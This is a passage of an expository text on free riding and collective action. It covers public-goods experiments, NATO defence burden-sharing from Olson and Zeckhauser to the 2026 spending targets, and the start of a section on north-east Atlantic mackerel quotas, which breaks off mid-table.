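People contribute a good deal at first and then less and less. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds, reshuffling the groups after each one. The average contribution began at about 8 tokens out of 20 and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. It declined in all six sessions.

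The Zurich students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start, so they probably didn't need several rounds to work out that keeping tokens pays better. Fischbacher and Gächter also point to a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni restarted the game and contributions recovered, which should not have happened if the players had merely learned to free ride.

A better explanation came from asking people how their contributions would depend on everyone else's. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave 44 students a table with a row for each average contribution the other three players might make, from 0 to 20, and asked them to write what they would contribute in each case. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used the table to set that person's contribution, based on what the other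 three had already chosen to give. The students played only once, so the person picked could not influence the others, and someone interested only in money should have written zero in every row.

Thirteen of the 44 did so. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. Six raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens and then lowered them, and three fitted none of these patterns. When Fischbacher and Gächter used the same table with their 140 students, they classed 55 per cent as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders.

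Most of the conditional cooperators did not quite match the others. Only four of the 22 did so exactly, and the rest mostly gave somewhat less. This shortfall is enough to make contributions decay, even in a group with no free riders. Averaged over all 140 students, the tables in the later experiment give the rule

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Suppose that four people all follow this rule and each expects the others to repeat what they did in the last round. If they begin at 8 tokens, they will contribute 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and will settle at about 1.7. All four are willing to cooperate, but they each give less than they expect from the others, so everyone then lowers their expectations.

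Real contributions fell more slowly than this. Players revised their beliefs only part of the way towards what they had just seen, and they gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to check whether growing pessimism alone could cause the decline. When simulated players formed beliefs as the real players had, but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at their starting level.

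Imperfect matching cannot be the whole explanation, because the length of the game also matters. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) had groups of ten play for 40 or 60 rounds. Contributions fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent of the tokens in the 40-round games, and from 51 to 19.2 per cent in the 60-round game. At any given round, contributions had fallen less in the longer games. A player who reacts only to what others have just done has no reason to care how many rounds remain. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people also contribute to encourage others, which is more worthwhile when many rounds remain. The evidence comes from only three long games, all with experienced players.

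### Paying to punish

In the basic game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players target individuals instead. After each round, players could see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce anyone's earnings.

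Punishment of this kind is itself a public good. Everyone gains if free riders start to contribute, but only the punisher pays, so each player would do better to leave the punishing to someone else. A purely selfish player would never punish in the last round and, by the reasoning above, would not do so earlier either. Yet players punished free riders heavily, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose sharply, and in some groups almost everyone eventually contributed everything.

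Later experiments showed how much the effect of punishment depends on who punishes whom. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate against those who had punished them. Many did, which made others less willing to punish and lowered contributions. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) compared student groups from sixteen places around the world and found that in some places, players often punished people who had contributed *more* than they had. Where this was common, the chance to punish increased cooperation much less. The problem can remain when one person holds the power to punish. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) cites a field experiment in which leaders with this power improved cooperation if they used it fairly, but reduced it if they punished contributors.

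Punishment also takes money from both the punisher and the target, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer, at least until the threat of punishment alone is enough to keep people contributing.

*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, by Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, compared groups of four with groups of 40 while keeping the individual return the same. Punishment still worked in the larger groups, even though each person could wait for dozens of others to do it, and it increased efficiency by more than in the groups of four. But laboratory participants can see every contribution on a screen, and few groups of 40 outside a laboratory have such good records.

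### Group size and the individual return

Olson predicted that large groups would do worse, partly because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit. Outside the laboratory, group size and individual return often change together, so experimenters have to vary them separately to test this.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups contributed less when the individual return from contributions fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, they contributed no less than the smaller groups.

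Isaac, Walker and Williams extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Paying so many people would have been expensive, so most of their participants were economics students who earned up to three points towards their course grade and made one decision every few days. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten when the individual return was 0.30, but size made no clear difference when it was 0.75. Three groups of 40 who played for cash contributed even more, so the high contributions were not a result of using grades instead of money.

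These returns are very high for a large group. At 0.30, a contributed token is worth 1.2 tokens to a group of four, but 30 to a group of 100. Returns in Olson's latent groups are not this high. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, so that each token was again worth 1.2 to the group, contributions fell quickly. In the one such group that played for cash, contributions had reached zero by the tenth round.

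Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, studied low returns much more thoroughly. They recruited 5,160 participants and linked laboratories in four German cities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. Each participant had 120 cents to divide in each of ten rounds. There were eight groups for every combination of size and return. Some people did not turn up, so nine of the sixteen groups of 100 had only 89 to 99 members. The table arranges most of their results by the value to the whole group of each euro contributed, which is the individual return multiplied by the number of members.

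| Value to the whole group of 1 euro contributed | Group size | Individual return | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 20 | 0.06 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.20 | 30 | 0.04 | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| 1.20 | 60 | 0.02 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 2.00 | 8 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 2.00 | 100 | 0.02 | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 2.40 | 40 | 0.06 | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| 2.40 | 60 | 0.04 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
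| 3.60 | 30 | 0.12 | 25.6% | 14.8% |
| 3.60 | 60 | 0.06 | 26.0% | 10.3% |
| 4.00 | 100 | 0.04 | 22.8% | 7.7% |

If the individual return stays at 0.04, larger groups contribute more. The average contribution rises from 10.3 per cent in groups of 30 to 20.2 per cent in groups of 60 and 22.8 per cent in groups of 100. If the group size stays at 60, increasing the return from 0.02 to 0.06 raises the average from 11.1 per cent to 26.0 per cent.

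A third comparison keeps the value to the whole group constant, so the individual return falls as the group grows. This is closer to Olson's tax cut, where a fixed benefit is split among more people. Between 20 and 60 members, size makes almost no difference to the average contribution. But when each euro contributed was worth 2.00 euros to the group as a whole, groups of 100 contributed only half as much as groups of eight.

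The effect of size therefore depends on the good, much as Oliver and Marwell argued. Larger groups do better when newcomers don't reduce anyone else's benefit, but not when everyone shares a fixed benefit. Two online experiments fit this pattern. In *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), players with an individual return of 0.5 contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four, but cooperation fell with size in a different game, where each person's benefit from full cooperation did not grow with the group. Many real goods lie between these cases, because early contributions help a lot and later ones add little. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) reports a test with such a good, in which middle-sized groups cooperated most.

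Although each player still loses by contributing, the value to the whole group may matter to players because it determines how many others have to join in before contributing pays. With a value of 1.20, about five-sixths of the group must contribute, whether that means 17 people out of 20 or 50 out of 60. With a value of 4.00, only a quarter must. Weimann and colleagues prefer a slightly different measure, the gap between the individual return and the lowest return at which the group would gain at all. They think a wider gap makes the advantage of cooperating more obvious. This measure fitted their data better in most of their tests, but they did not ask players what they had noticed, so the psychological explanation remains a guess.

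#### What this means for Olson's claim

Weimann and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Olson, and the results clearly do so on one point. Olson expected a latent group to provide nothing without coercion or some separate reward. But in the groups of 60 and 100 where each euro given returned only two or four cents to the giver, players gave between 26 and 39 per cent of their money in the first round.

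But even the groups of 100 with the higher return missed out on more than three-quarters of the possible gain, because in this game a group achieves the same share of the possible gain as the share of its money that it contributes. By the last round, contributions in these large groups were between 3 and 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the groups of eight.

The groups of eight also lacked most of what Olson thought would help a small group. Their members were anonymous, could not talk and saw only the group's average contribution, so nobody could tell who had stopped contributing. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that talking face to face greatly increases cooperation in other experiments. The experiment therefore shows that large groups do not fail merely because they are large. It provides much less evidence about whether a real group of eight, whose members know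 one another, would do better than a real group of a hundred.

An individual return of 0.02 is not especially low for a large group. The return is 0.003 in Hume's meadow, and it may be far lower for a national tax cut or a strong union. Returns this low are hard to test in an experiment, because a return of 0.003 creates a free-rider problem only in a group of more than 333 people.

### Missing a target

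In all these games each contribution adds the same amount to the good. A threshold changes the incentives, because a single contribution can then determine whether the group succeeds. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Six students each received 40 euros and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 euros, they kept whatever money they had left. If it did not, each of them lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

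An equal share of the target was 20 euros, which left each player with 20. A player could instead pay nothing and take the risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group missed the target | Average outcome if nobody paid | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 euros | 5 out of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 1 out of 10 |
| 10% | 36 euros | 0 out of 10 |

At 10 per cent, groups could expect to do better by taking the risk, so their failure to reach the target was not a free-rider problem. At 50 per cent, reaching the target and taking the risk were equally good on average. Groups were clearly better off reaching the target only at 90 per cent, and half of them still narrowly missed it. They had a strong common interest in reaching it, but each player also had an interest in letting somebody else pay the last few euros.

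These players knew how much they needed, but the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which the threshold was uncertain. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*: uncertainty about the threshold generally makes cooperation harder, and groups recover only when the range of possible thresholds becomes narrow.

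Fernández Domingos and colleagues use a model that makes the reason clear. Let c be the fraction of a person's money that contributing costs, and r the chance of losing everything if the group fails. Contributing is worthwhile for that person only if

chance of being pivotal > c / r

Suppose that contributing costs a tenth of a person's money and failure carries a 90 per cent risk. A selfish person will then contribute only if the chance that their contribution decides the outcome is more than one in nine. If everyone knows that the group needs 20 contributors and 19 others have already agreed, that chance is 100 per cent. But if the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 30, the chance falls to one in twenty, and a selfish person will keep the money. Narrowing the range to eight possible numbers would raise the chance to one in eight and make contributing worthwhile again.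 A known threshold could have sustained cooperation, but uncertainty makes the game more like an ordinary public goods game, where each contribution helps a little but costs the giver more than it returns.

One remedy is to find out where the threshold is. In the model of Fernández Domingos and colleagues, individuals can pay to learn it. Groups are more successful when this information is cheap and less successful when it is expensive. If buyers share what they learn with their group, the information is itself a public good, and cooperation becomes possible at lower levels of risk. False information has the opposite effect, especially when it starts with the best-connected people. These results come from a simulated population, and few experiments have yet tested buying information about a threshold.

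### Honduran villages and larger stakes

Most of these experiments involved students playing for small sums over an hour or two. Papamichalis and colleagues took the public goods game to 134 villages in western Honduras between June 2022 and June 2023. The 2,591 adults who took part played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five from the same village. Each player had 12 lempiras a round. The experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.4 lempiras for each one they contributed, the same rate of return as in Zurich. A typical cash income in the area was about 50 lempiras a day, and players took home between 98 and 290.

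Contributions fell much less than they usually do in a laboratory, from a little over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from roughly 60 to 50 per cent. The number of people who contributed nothing rose from 165 in the first round to 224 in the last, still under a tenth of the players. The reason the villagers kept cooperating is unclear. They were playing for much larger sums relative to their incomes, but Papamichalis and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the stakes did not by itself increase cooperation. The players also knew that the others in their group were neighbours, though not which ones, and nobody had told them how many rounds there would be.

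Papamichalis and colleagues argue that cooperation split early into a high path and a low one, and they identify a "tipping point" at 5.75 lempiras. But they also report that people who gave less than 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than 5.75 tended to give less. This is the reverse of tipping, which would make small differences grow.

The evidence that individuals differed persistently is stronger. The analysis sorts players into a low state, averaging about 4 lempiras, and a high state, averaging about 9, and a player in either state had at least a 97 per cent chance of being in the same state the next round. This could also explain why villages were likely to finish with high contributions if more than about 60 per cent of the players had started above 5.75 lempiras. A village that begins with many generous players will probably end with many, even if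 none of them influences anyone else. People played only in groups of five, so they never saw what most of the village was doing.

It is also unclear how strongly the villagers responded to one another, because two analyses by Papamichalis and colleagues give very different results. In one, a player's contribution had almost no link to what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. In the other, designed to isolate cause and effect, players matched a change in the others' contributions almost one for one, which would fit the conditional cooperation in Zurich.

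The closest link to a real shared resource comes from a 2010 study by Devesh Rustagi and others, described by Papamichalis and colleagues, of groups in Ethiopia that manage forests in common. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators, and groups that spent more effort on monitoring, were better at keeping up contributions and following the rules. A person's behaviour in a short game can therefore give some indication of how a group will treat a forest over many years. But the forest users could also watch each other and enforce their rules, which most laboratory groups cannot do. The steep decay in anonymous games is probably a better guide to what happens without monitoring and enforcement than to what real groups usually achieve.

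## NATO and the sharing of defence costs

In most of these experiments, every player had the same money and the same return from the common project, but the members of a military alliance can be very unequal. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has 32 members, from the United States to Iceland, which has no armed forces. Under Article 5 of their treaty, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. If that promise deters an enemy, it protects every member, whatever each spends on its own forces.

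Olson suspected that small allies exploit large ones. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), he and the economist Richard Zeckhauser worked out what each ally would spend if it considered only its own interests, and compared the result with NATO's budgets.

### A large ally and a small one

Suppose that two allies face the same enemy and that each one's forces protect both. If D is their total spending on defence, each ally's net benefit is

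a × ln D − its own spending

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant that measures how much the ally values defence. The logarithm makes each unit of defence worth less than the one before. When the total is D, one more unit is worth about a / D to the ally and costs 1.

If a is 8 for the large ally and 2 for the small one, the large ally keeps spending until 8 / D = 1, so it buys 8 units. The small ally would buy 2 units if it were alone, but with 8 already provided, another unit is worth only 0.25 to it, so it buys none. The large ally pays the whole bill for four-fifths of the benefit. This makes the pair a privileged group in Olson's sense, but it still gets too little defence. By Samuelson's condition, the best total for the pair is 10, where (8 + 2) / D = 1.

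| Large ally's constant | Large ally spends | Small ally spends | Total defence | Best total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the large ally starts to value defence half as much, total defence falls from 8 to 4. The small ally still pays nothing, because another unit costs 1 but is worth only 0.50 to it. It starts to pay only when the large ally's constant drops below 2, and it then buys only 2 units.

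The small ally free rides just as much when the alliance's total defence is 8 as when it is 4. But at 8 the alliance has most of the defence it needs, so the free riding seems unfair rather than dangerous. A large contributor can hide small allies' free riding in this way until it withdraws.

Olson and Zeckhauser propose that allies share the cost of each extra unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it, as Olson's landlord and tenant could do with their fertiliser. Suppose the small ally agrees to pay a fifth of the cost of anything above 8 units. Each extra unit then costs the large ally 0.80 and the small one 0.20, and both want to stop at 10. The two extra units cost the small ally 0.40 and are worth about 0.45 to it, so it gains slightly. It would not agree to pay a fifth of the cost of all 10 units, because it would then pay 2 for the same extra protection.

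### Moving money between allies

In this example, an ally's income does not affect how much defence it buys, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought income mattered a good deal in practice. They treated free protection from an ally as equivalent to extra income, which a government would normally divide between defence and other things. A small ally would therefore cut its own forces but not necessarily abolish them.

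Suppose each ally's satisfaction is the alliance's total defence spending multiplied by the money that ally has left for everything else. Each ally will then spend on defence until the money it has left equals that total. If the others together already spend more on defence than an ally's whole income, that ally will spend nothing.

| Incomes of the two allies | Defence spending | Share of income spent | Total defence |
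|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 33% and 33% | 40 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 43% and 20% | 40 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 50% and 0% | 40 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 and 0 | 50% and 0% | 45 |

The richer ally spends a larger share of its income on defence, as Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, but total defence stays at 40 in the first three rows. When 10 of income moves from one ally to the other, the recipient spends 10 more on defence and the other spends 10 less, so each has the same protection and the same amount left over as before.

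This is an example of the neutrality theorem, which the economist Peter Warr published in 1983. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in 1986, showing that redistribution leaves the total unchanged as long as nobody loses more than they were contributing. The last row does not meet that condition. The poorer ally was already contributing nothing, so it cannot cut its defence spending when it loses another 10, while the richer ally spends half its gain on defence, and the total rises. The theorem implies that a rich ally cannot increase total defence by giving money to a poorer one that already contributes. It assumes that defence costs the same everywhere and that allies care only about the total, not about whose forces provide it.

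In a 1988 paper, James Andreoni asked what would happen to such a group as it grew. If every ally has an income of 60, nine allies will provide 54 units in total, or 6 each. Ninety-nine will provide 59.4, or 0.60 each, although the best total for them would be 2,970. The total never reaches 60, however many join. Allies with lower incomes stop contributing as the group grows. Five allies with incomes of 60 provide 50 units, which is enough for an ally with an income of 50 to stop paying. Andreoni proved that if people have the same tastes but different incomes, the proportion who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows, until only the richest still give. Since people at all income levels give to charity, he concluded that they must also value the act of giving.

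NATO's budgets don't fit the pure theory either. Both examples predict that when one member is as dominant as the United States, most of the others will spend little or nothing, but Iceland is the only member without armed forces.

### The figures for 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the milder prediction that larger allies spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence. They ranked fourteen members, leaving out Iceland, by national product in 1964 and by the share of it spent on defence. The United States spent 9.0 per cent, Britain 7.0, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.490, statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A separate set of figures for 1960 gave 0.635. Differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

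With only fourteen countries, a single one can change the result substantially. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, more than any ally except the United States. The 1964 correlation would be 0.73 without Portugal but only 0.36 without the United States, too low to be significant. The figures are therefore better evidence that the largest ally paid more than its share than that burdens rose steadily with size among the rest.

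A second test used depots, pipelines and other joint facilities. Each ally paid the full cost of its own forces, but the allies split the cost of these facilities by agreed percentages, much like the remedy in the two-ally example. The pattern reversed, and larger members spent a smaller percentage of their income on these facilities (a correlation of −0.538). In 1960 the United States accounted for about 74 per cent of the fourteen allies' military budgets but only 37 per cent of the cost of joint facilities. American generosity cannot easily explain both numbers. But Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that the smaller members also had their own reasons to pay, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

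NATO members still share some costs through common funds, but on a small scale. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts these funds at about €4.6 billion in 2025, less than half of one per cent of the allies' defence spending. The United States pays about 14.9 per cent, under a formula based on national income.

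### National benefits and later tests

Portugal spent so much because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. It raised troops for its own purposes, but they also added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser saw that such private benefits reduce free riding, and concluded, oddly, that allies who distrust each other may have larger forces than allies who agree about everything.

The link between a member's size and its defence burden weakened after the late 1960s. In 1967 NATO had adopted a strategy of "flexible response", which relied less on the threat of all-out nuclear war and more on conventional forces. A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack on any member, but a tank division mainly protects the country where it is stationed. Economists led by Todd Sandler explained the weaker link with a "joint product" model, in which an ally has less reason to free ride when it keeps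 more of the benefit of its spending for itself.

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. If weapons that limit damage make a large country safer, it can defend a small ally at less risk to itself, so the small ally benefits too. They also argue that comparing countries' budgets is a poor test of free-riding. The United States has troops in 150 countries and similarly widespread interests, so it would outspend Denmark even if Denmark did not rely on it at all.

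They therefore compared how fast budgets grew between 1956 and 1988. For each smaller ally, they estimated how much its spending rose for every extra per cent of growth in American spending, and for every per cent by which Soviet growth exceeded American growth. They counted the ally as a free rider if the two responses added up to less than 1, as responses of 0.3 and 0.4 would.

By this measure, the great majority of the smaller allies were free riders, but the smallest did not free ride more than the others. Geography mattered more than size. With Portugal excluded, allies free rode less if they bordered a country in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, and they free rode more the farther their capitals were from Moscow. The method avoids the problem of America's wider interests, but it cannot detect free riding by an ally that has always spent too little and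 raises its budget in step with the others.

Evidence from other alliances is less favourable to the theory. The political scientist Josh Alley studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, measuring each member's economic weight by its share of the alliance's combined GDP. He found little sign that small members free ride (Poli Sci Data, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*). According to Statecraft Lab (2021), two possible reasons are that an alliance's security is only partly a public good and that members bargain over what each will do.

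In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka disputes that NATO's European members chose to free ride. On this account, they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a grand bargain with the United States, and their low defence budgets reflect that deal. Giving up nuclear weapons can be a contribution that does not appear in a defence budget, but the bargain does not explain why a country would also keep too few tanks or too little ammunition.

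Together, these tests count heavily against the idea that smaller allies free ride more. The evidence that NATO's other members have relied on the United States is stronger, but it is difficult to say how much they have relied on it, because nobody can observe what they would have spent on defence without it.

### From 2 per cent to 5 per cent

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. National leaders repeated this as a goal in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and made it a minimum in 2023. By CSIS's count, which leaves out Iceland, only three of 27 members met the guideline in 2014 and only seven of 29 in 2022.

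At their summit in The Hague in 2025, the allies committed to spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 per cent is for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Spain negotiated an exemption. According to NATO (2026), the European members and Canada raised their combined spending from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, and by nearly 20 per cent after inflation in 2025 alone.

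NATO published new estimates of defence spending in July 2026, just before its summit in Ankara. *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reports that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had missed even the old target in 2025. For 2026, NATO expected Lithuania to spend 5.33 per cent of GDP on core defence, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece, all above 3.5 per cent. The estimates were 3.17 per cent for the United States, 2.69 for Germany, 2.56 for Britain and 2.22 for France. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that 17 allies were also on course to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline that year.

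In 1964 the United States, the largest ally, spent the highest share of its income on defence, but three of the smallest allies now spend the highest shares. The United States still spends more in dollars than all the other allies combined. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives 2026 figures of $850 billion for the United States and about $634 billion for the European members and Canada. The European and Canadian share of the total was 30.3 per cent in 2021 and should reach 42.7 per cent in 2026.

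NATO leaders in Ankara announced more than $50 billion of new weapons purchases and €70 billion of military support for Ukraine in 2026. They also announced €27 billion for fuel depots and pipelines (NATO, 2026).

### Threat, pressure or doubt

The allies may be spending more because Russia has become more dangerous, because the United States has pressed them to, or because they are less sure that it would defend them.

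The timing suggests that the rise in spending was mainly a response to Russia. CSIS estimates that spending by the European members and Canada grew by 33 per cent after inflation from 2014 to 2022, or about 4 per cent a year, and by 54 per cent in the three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, or about 15 per cent a year. DW reports growth of more than 19 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 increase came before the Hague commitment and before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Trump has pressed the allies hard to spend more, however, and governments could already see in 2024 that he might return.

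Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia, spend a larger share of GDP on defence than Belgium, Portugal and Italy, which are close to 2 per cent. Spain has ruled out going beyond 2.1 per cent, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). All of these countries faced American pressure, so it cannot explain the difference. Greece is far from Russia, but its long-standing rivalry with Turkey, another ally, gives it a private reason to arm.

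In the two-ally example, if a threat doubled both constants, to 16 and 4, the large ally would spend 16 and the small one would still spend nothing. The small ally would contribute only if it came to value defence more than the large one. Russia's invasion may have had roughly this effect on the countries nearest Russia. Olson and Zeckhauser also thought that free riding could disappear in extreme danger, because a frightened country treats its allies' forces as an addition to its own rather than a replacement. For example, Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces arrived in growing strength.

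Pressure probably explains more about the countries at the bottom of the list. Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) describes the Hague commitment as a response to Trump's demands. DW lists ten countries that reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent of GDP for 2025. They would be unlikely to land so close to the 2 per cent target if they had set their budgets by their own view of the danger. Three of the ten, Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, turned out to have missed it. A published target is a weak selective incentive, since a government that falls short faces embarrassment and American anger. The target did little between 2006 and 2014, when the threat seemed remote.

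Doubt about the United States is harder to measure, because the countries most exposed to Russia also have the most to lose if American help does not arrive. Article 5 leaves room for such doubt, since it obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". A government that thinks its allies might do very little has less reason to free ride, because its own forces become more of a private good.

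Doubt seems to matter more in the decisions of 2026, some of which concern jobs that American forces used to do. UNITED24 Media's *European allies and Canada add over 90B to defense spending* reports that the United States has adjusted the forces it pledges to NATO and that the other allies are providing more of the conventional ones, although Washington has assured them that its nuclear protection remains solid. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) also describes the European members and Canada as filling gaps left by a declining American role. In July, twelve allies promised to take more responsibility for the North Atlantic, the Baltic and the Arctic, according to the Norwegian government's *Joint Commitment by European Allies and Canada to take greater responsibility* (2026).

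Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large ally could not gain much by threatening to withdraw, because it would be endangering something it valued more than anyone else did. That reasoning is weaker if the large ally now values it less. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that American payments to NATO would depend on whether other members met their targets, and announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe. Hürriyet Daily News' *US begins review of force presence in Europe* dates its start to 27 July, so it should finish in January 2027. The review's stated aim is for Europe to take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence. If the US withdrew, the other members would have to replace whatever part of the $850 billion has been protecting them, though much of that sum pays for American forces elsewhere in the world. Some of those members have barely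 reached the target they set in 2006.

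## Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

A country can free ride on its neighbours' restraint in using any common-pool resource, such as fish, as well as on its allies' spending. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon explained why open fisheries tend to make no profit. Boats keep joining as long as the average boat earns more than it costs to run. Each new boat reduces the others' catches, but its owner has no reason to count that loss. Entry stops only when the average boat breaks even, so even a rich fishing ground ends up yielding no profit.

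The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its usual name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets the whole value of the cow but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing. Hardin expected every herdsman to keep adding cows until the pasture was ruined, unless private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" stopped them. He later conceded that he should have specified an unmanaged commons, since many shared pastures have rules.

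### How much profit the users keep

Gordon's boats and Hardin's herdsmen are so numerous that each bears almost none of the damage it does. The loss is smaller when there are fewer users, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose each boat in a bay earns 120 − E after costs, where E is the total number of boats. A single owner would run 60 boats, each earning 60, for a total profit of 3,600, which is the most the bay can yield.

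Now suppose that N equal fleets share the bay and each has e boats. One more boat earns its fleet about 120 − E, but it also takes 1 from each of that fleet's existing boats, a loss of e. A fleet therefore stops adding boats when 120 − E = e. Since E is N × e, each fleet has 120/(N + 1) boats, and each boat earns 120/(N + 1) too. The total profit is N × (120/(N + 1))². Dividing by 3,600 gives the share of the greatest possible profit that the fleets earn together:

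4N / (N + 1)²

The 120 has cancelled out, so the result is the same for any fishery where the return falls in a straight line.

| Equal fleets | Boats in total | Total profit | Share of the greatest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 100% |
| 2 | 80 | 3,200 | 89% |
| 7 | 105 | 1,575 | 44% |
| 100 | 119 | 141 | 4% |

Owners of larger fleets have more reason to hold back. With 60 boats in the bay, a sixty-first would earn 59 and reduce the earnings of each of the others by 1. An owner of all 60 would lose 1 overall by adding it, while an owner of 30 would gain 29 and an owner of three would gain 56. A user with a small share of the catch bears a small share of the damage, so it has the most to gain from expanding. The small ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory has a similar advantage.

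A partial agreement may not help its members. Suppose some of seven equal fleets agree to act as one, and the rest respond with whatever number of boats suits them best.

| Fleets in the agreement | Boats in total | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | – | 225 |
| Four | 96 | 144 | 576 |
| Five | 90 | 180 | 900 |
| Six | 80 | 267 | 1,600 |
| All seven | 60 | 514 | – |

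The smallest worthwhile coalition is six out of seven. If only four or five join, the outsiders expand so much as the members cut back that the members would be better off with no agreement. Schelling's whalers faced the same difficulty. If the outsiders kept to 15 boats each, an agreement among four would be worthwhile.

### New waters and new claims

Seven parties catch nearly all the mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six coastal states with a claim to the stock: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union, which negotiates as a single party. Russia, the seventh, fishes mainly in international waters.

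In the late 2000s mackerel began to feed farther north and west in summer. Scientists have linked the move to warmer water and to the growth of the stock, but disagree about how much each mattered. Fishing quickly followed. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives scientific advice to the governments that share the stock. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) puts Iceland's catch at 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011, and Greenland's from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. Together the three took 3 per cent of the total catch in 2006 and 29 per cent in 2014.

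The newcomers could argue that the fish now fed in their waters, while the older fishing nations could point to decades of catches. Norway and the Faroes declared their own quota in 2009, Iceland set another, and from 2010 the parties had no common quotas. According to the Norwegian fisheries directorate's *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025), Norway, the EU and the Faroes had a three-party agreement from 2014 to 2020. After that, most quotas were unilateral. By then Britain had left the EU and become a separate party.

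The table compares the highest catch that ICES advised each year with the sum of the parties' quotas and with what they caught.

| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 53% | 8.9 |
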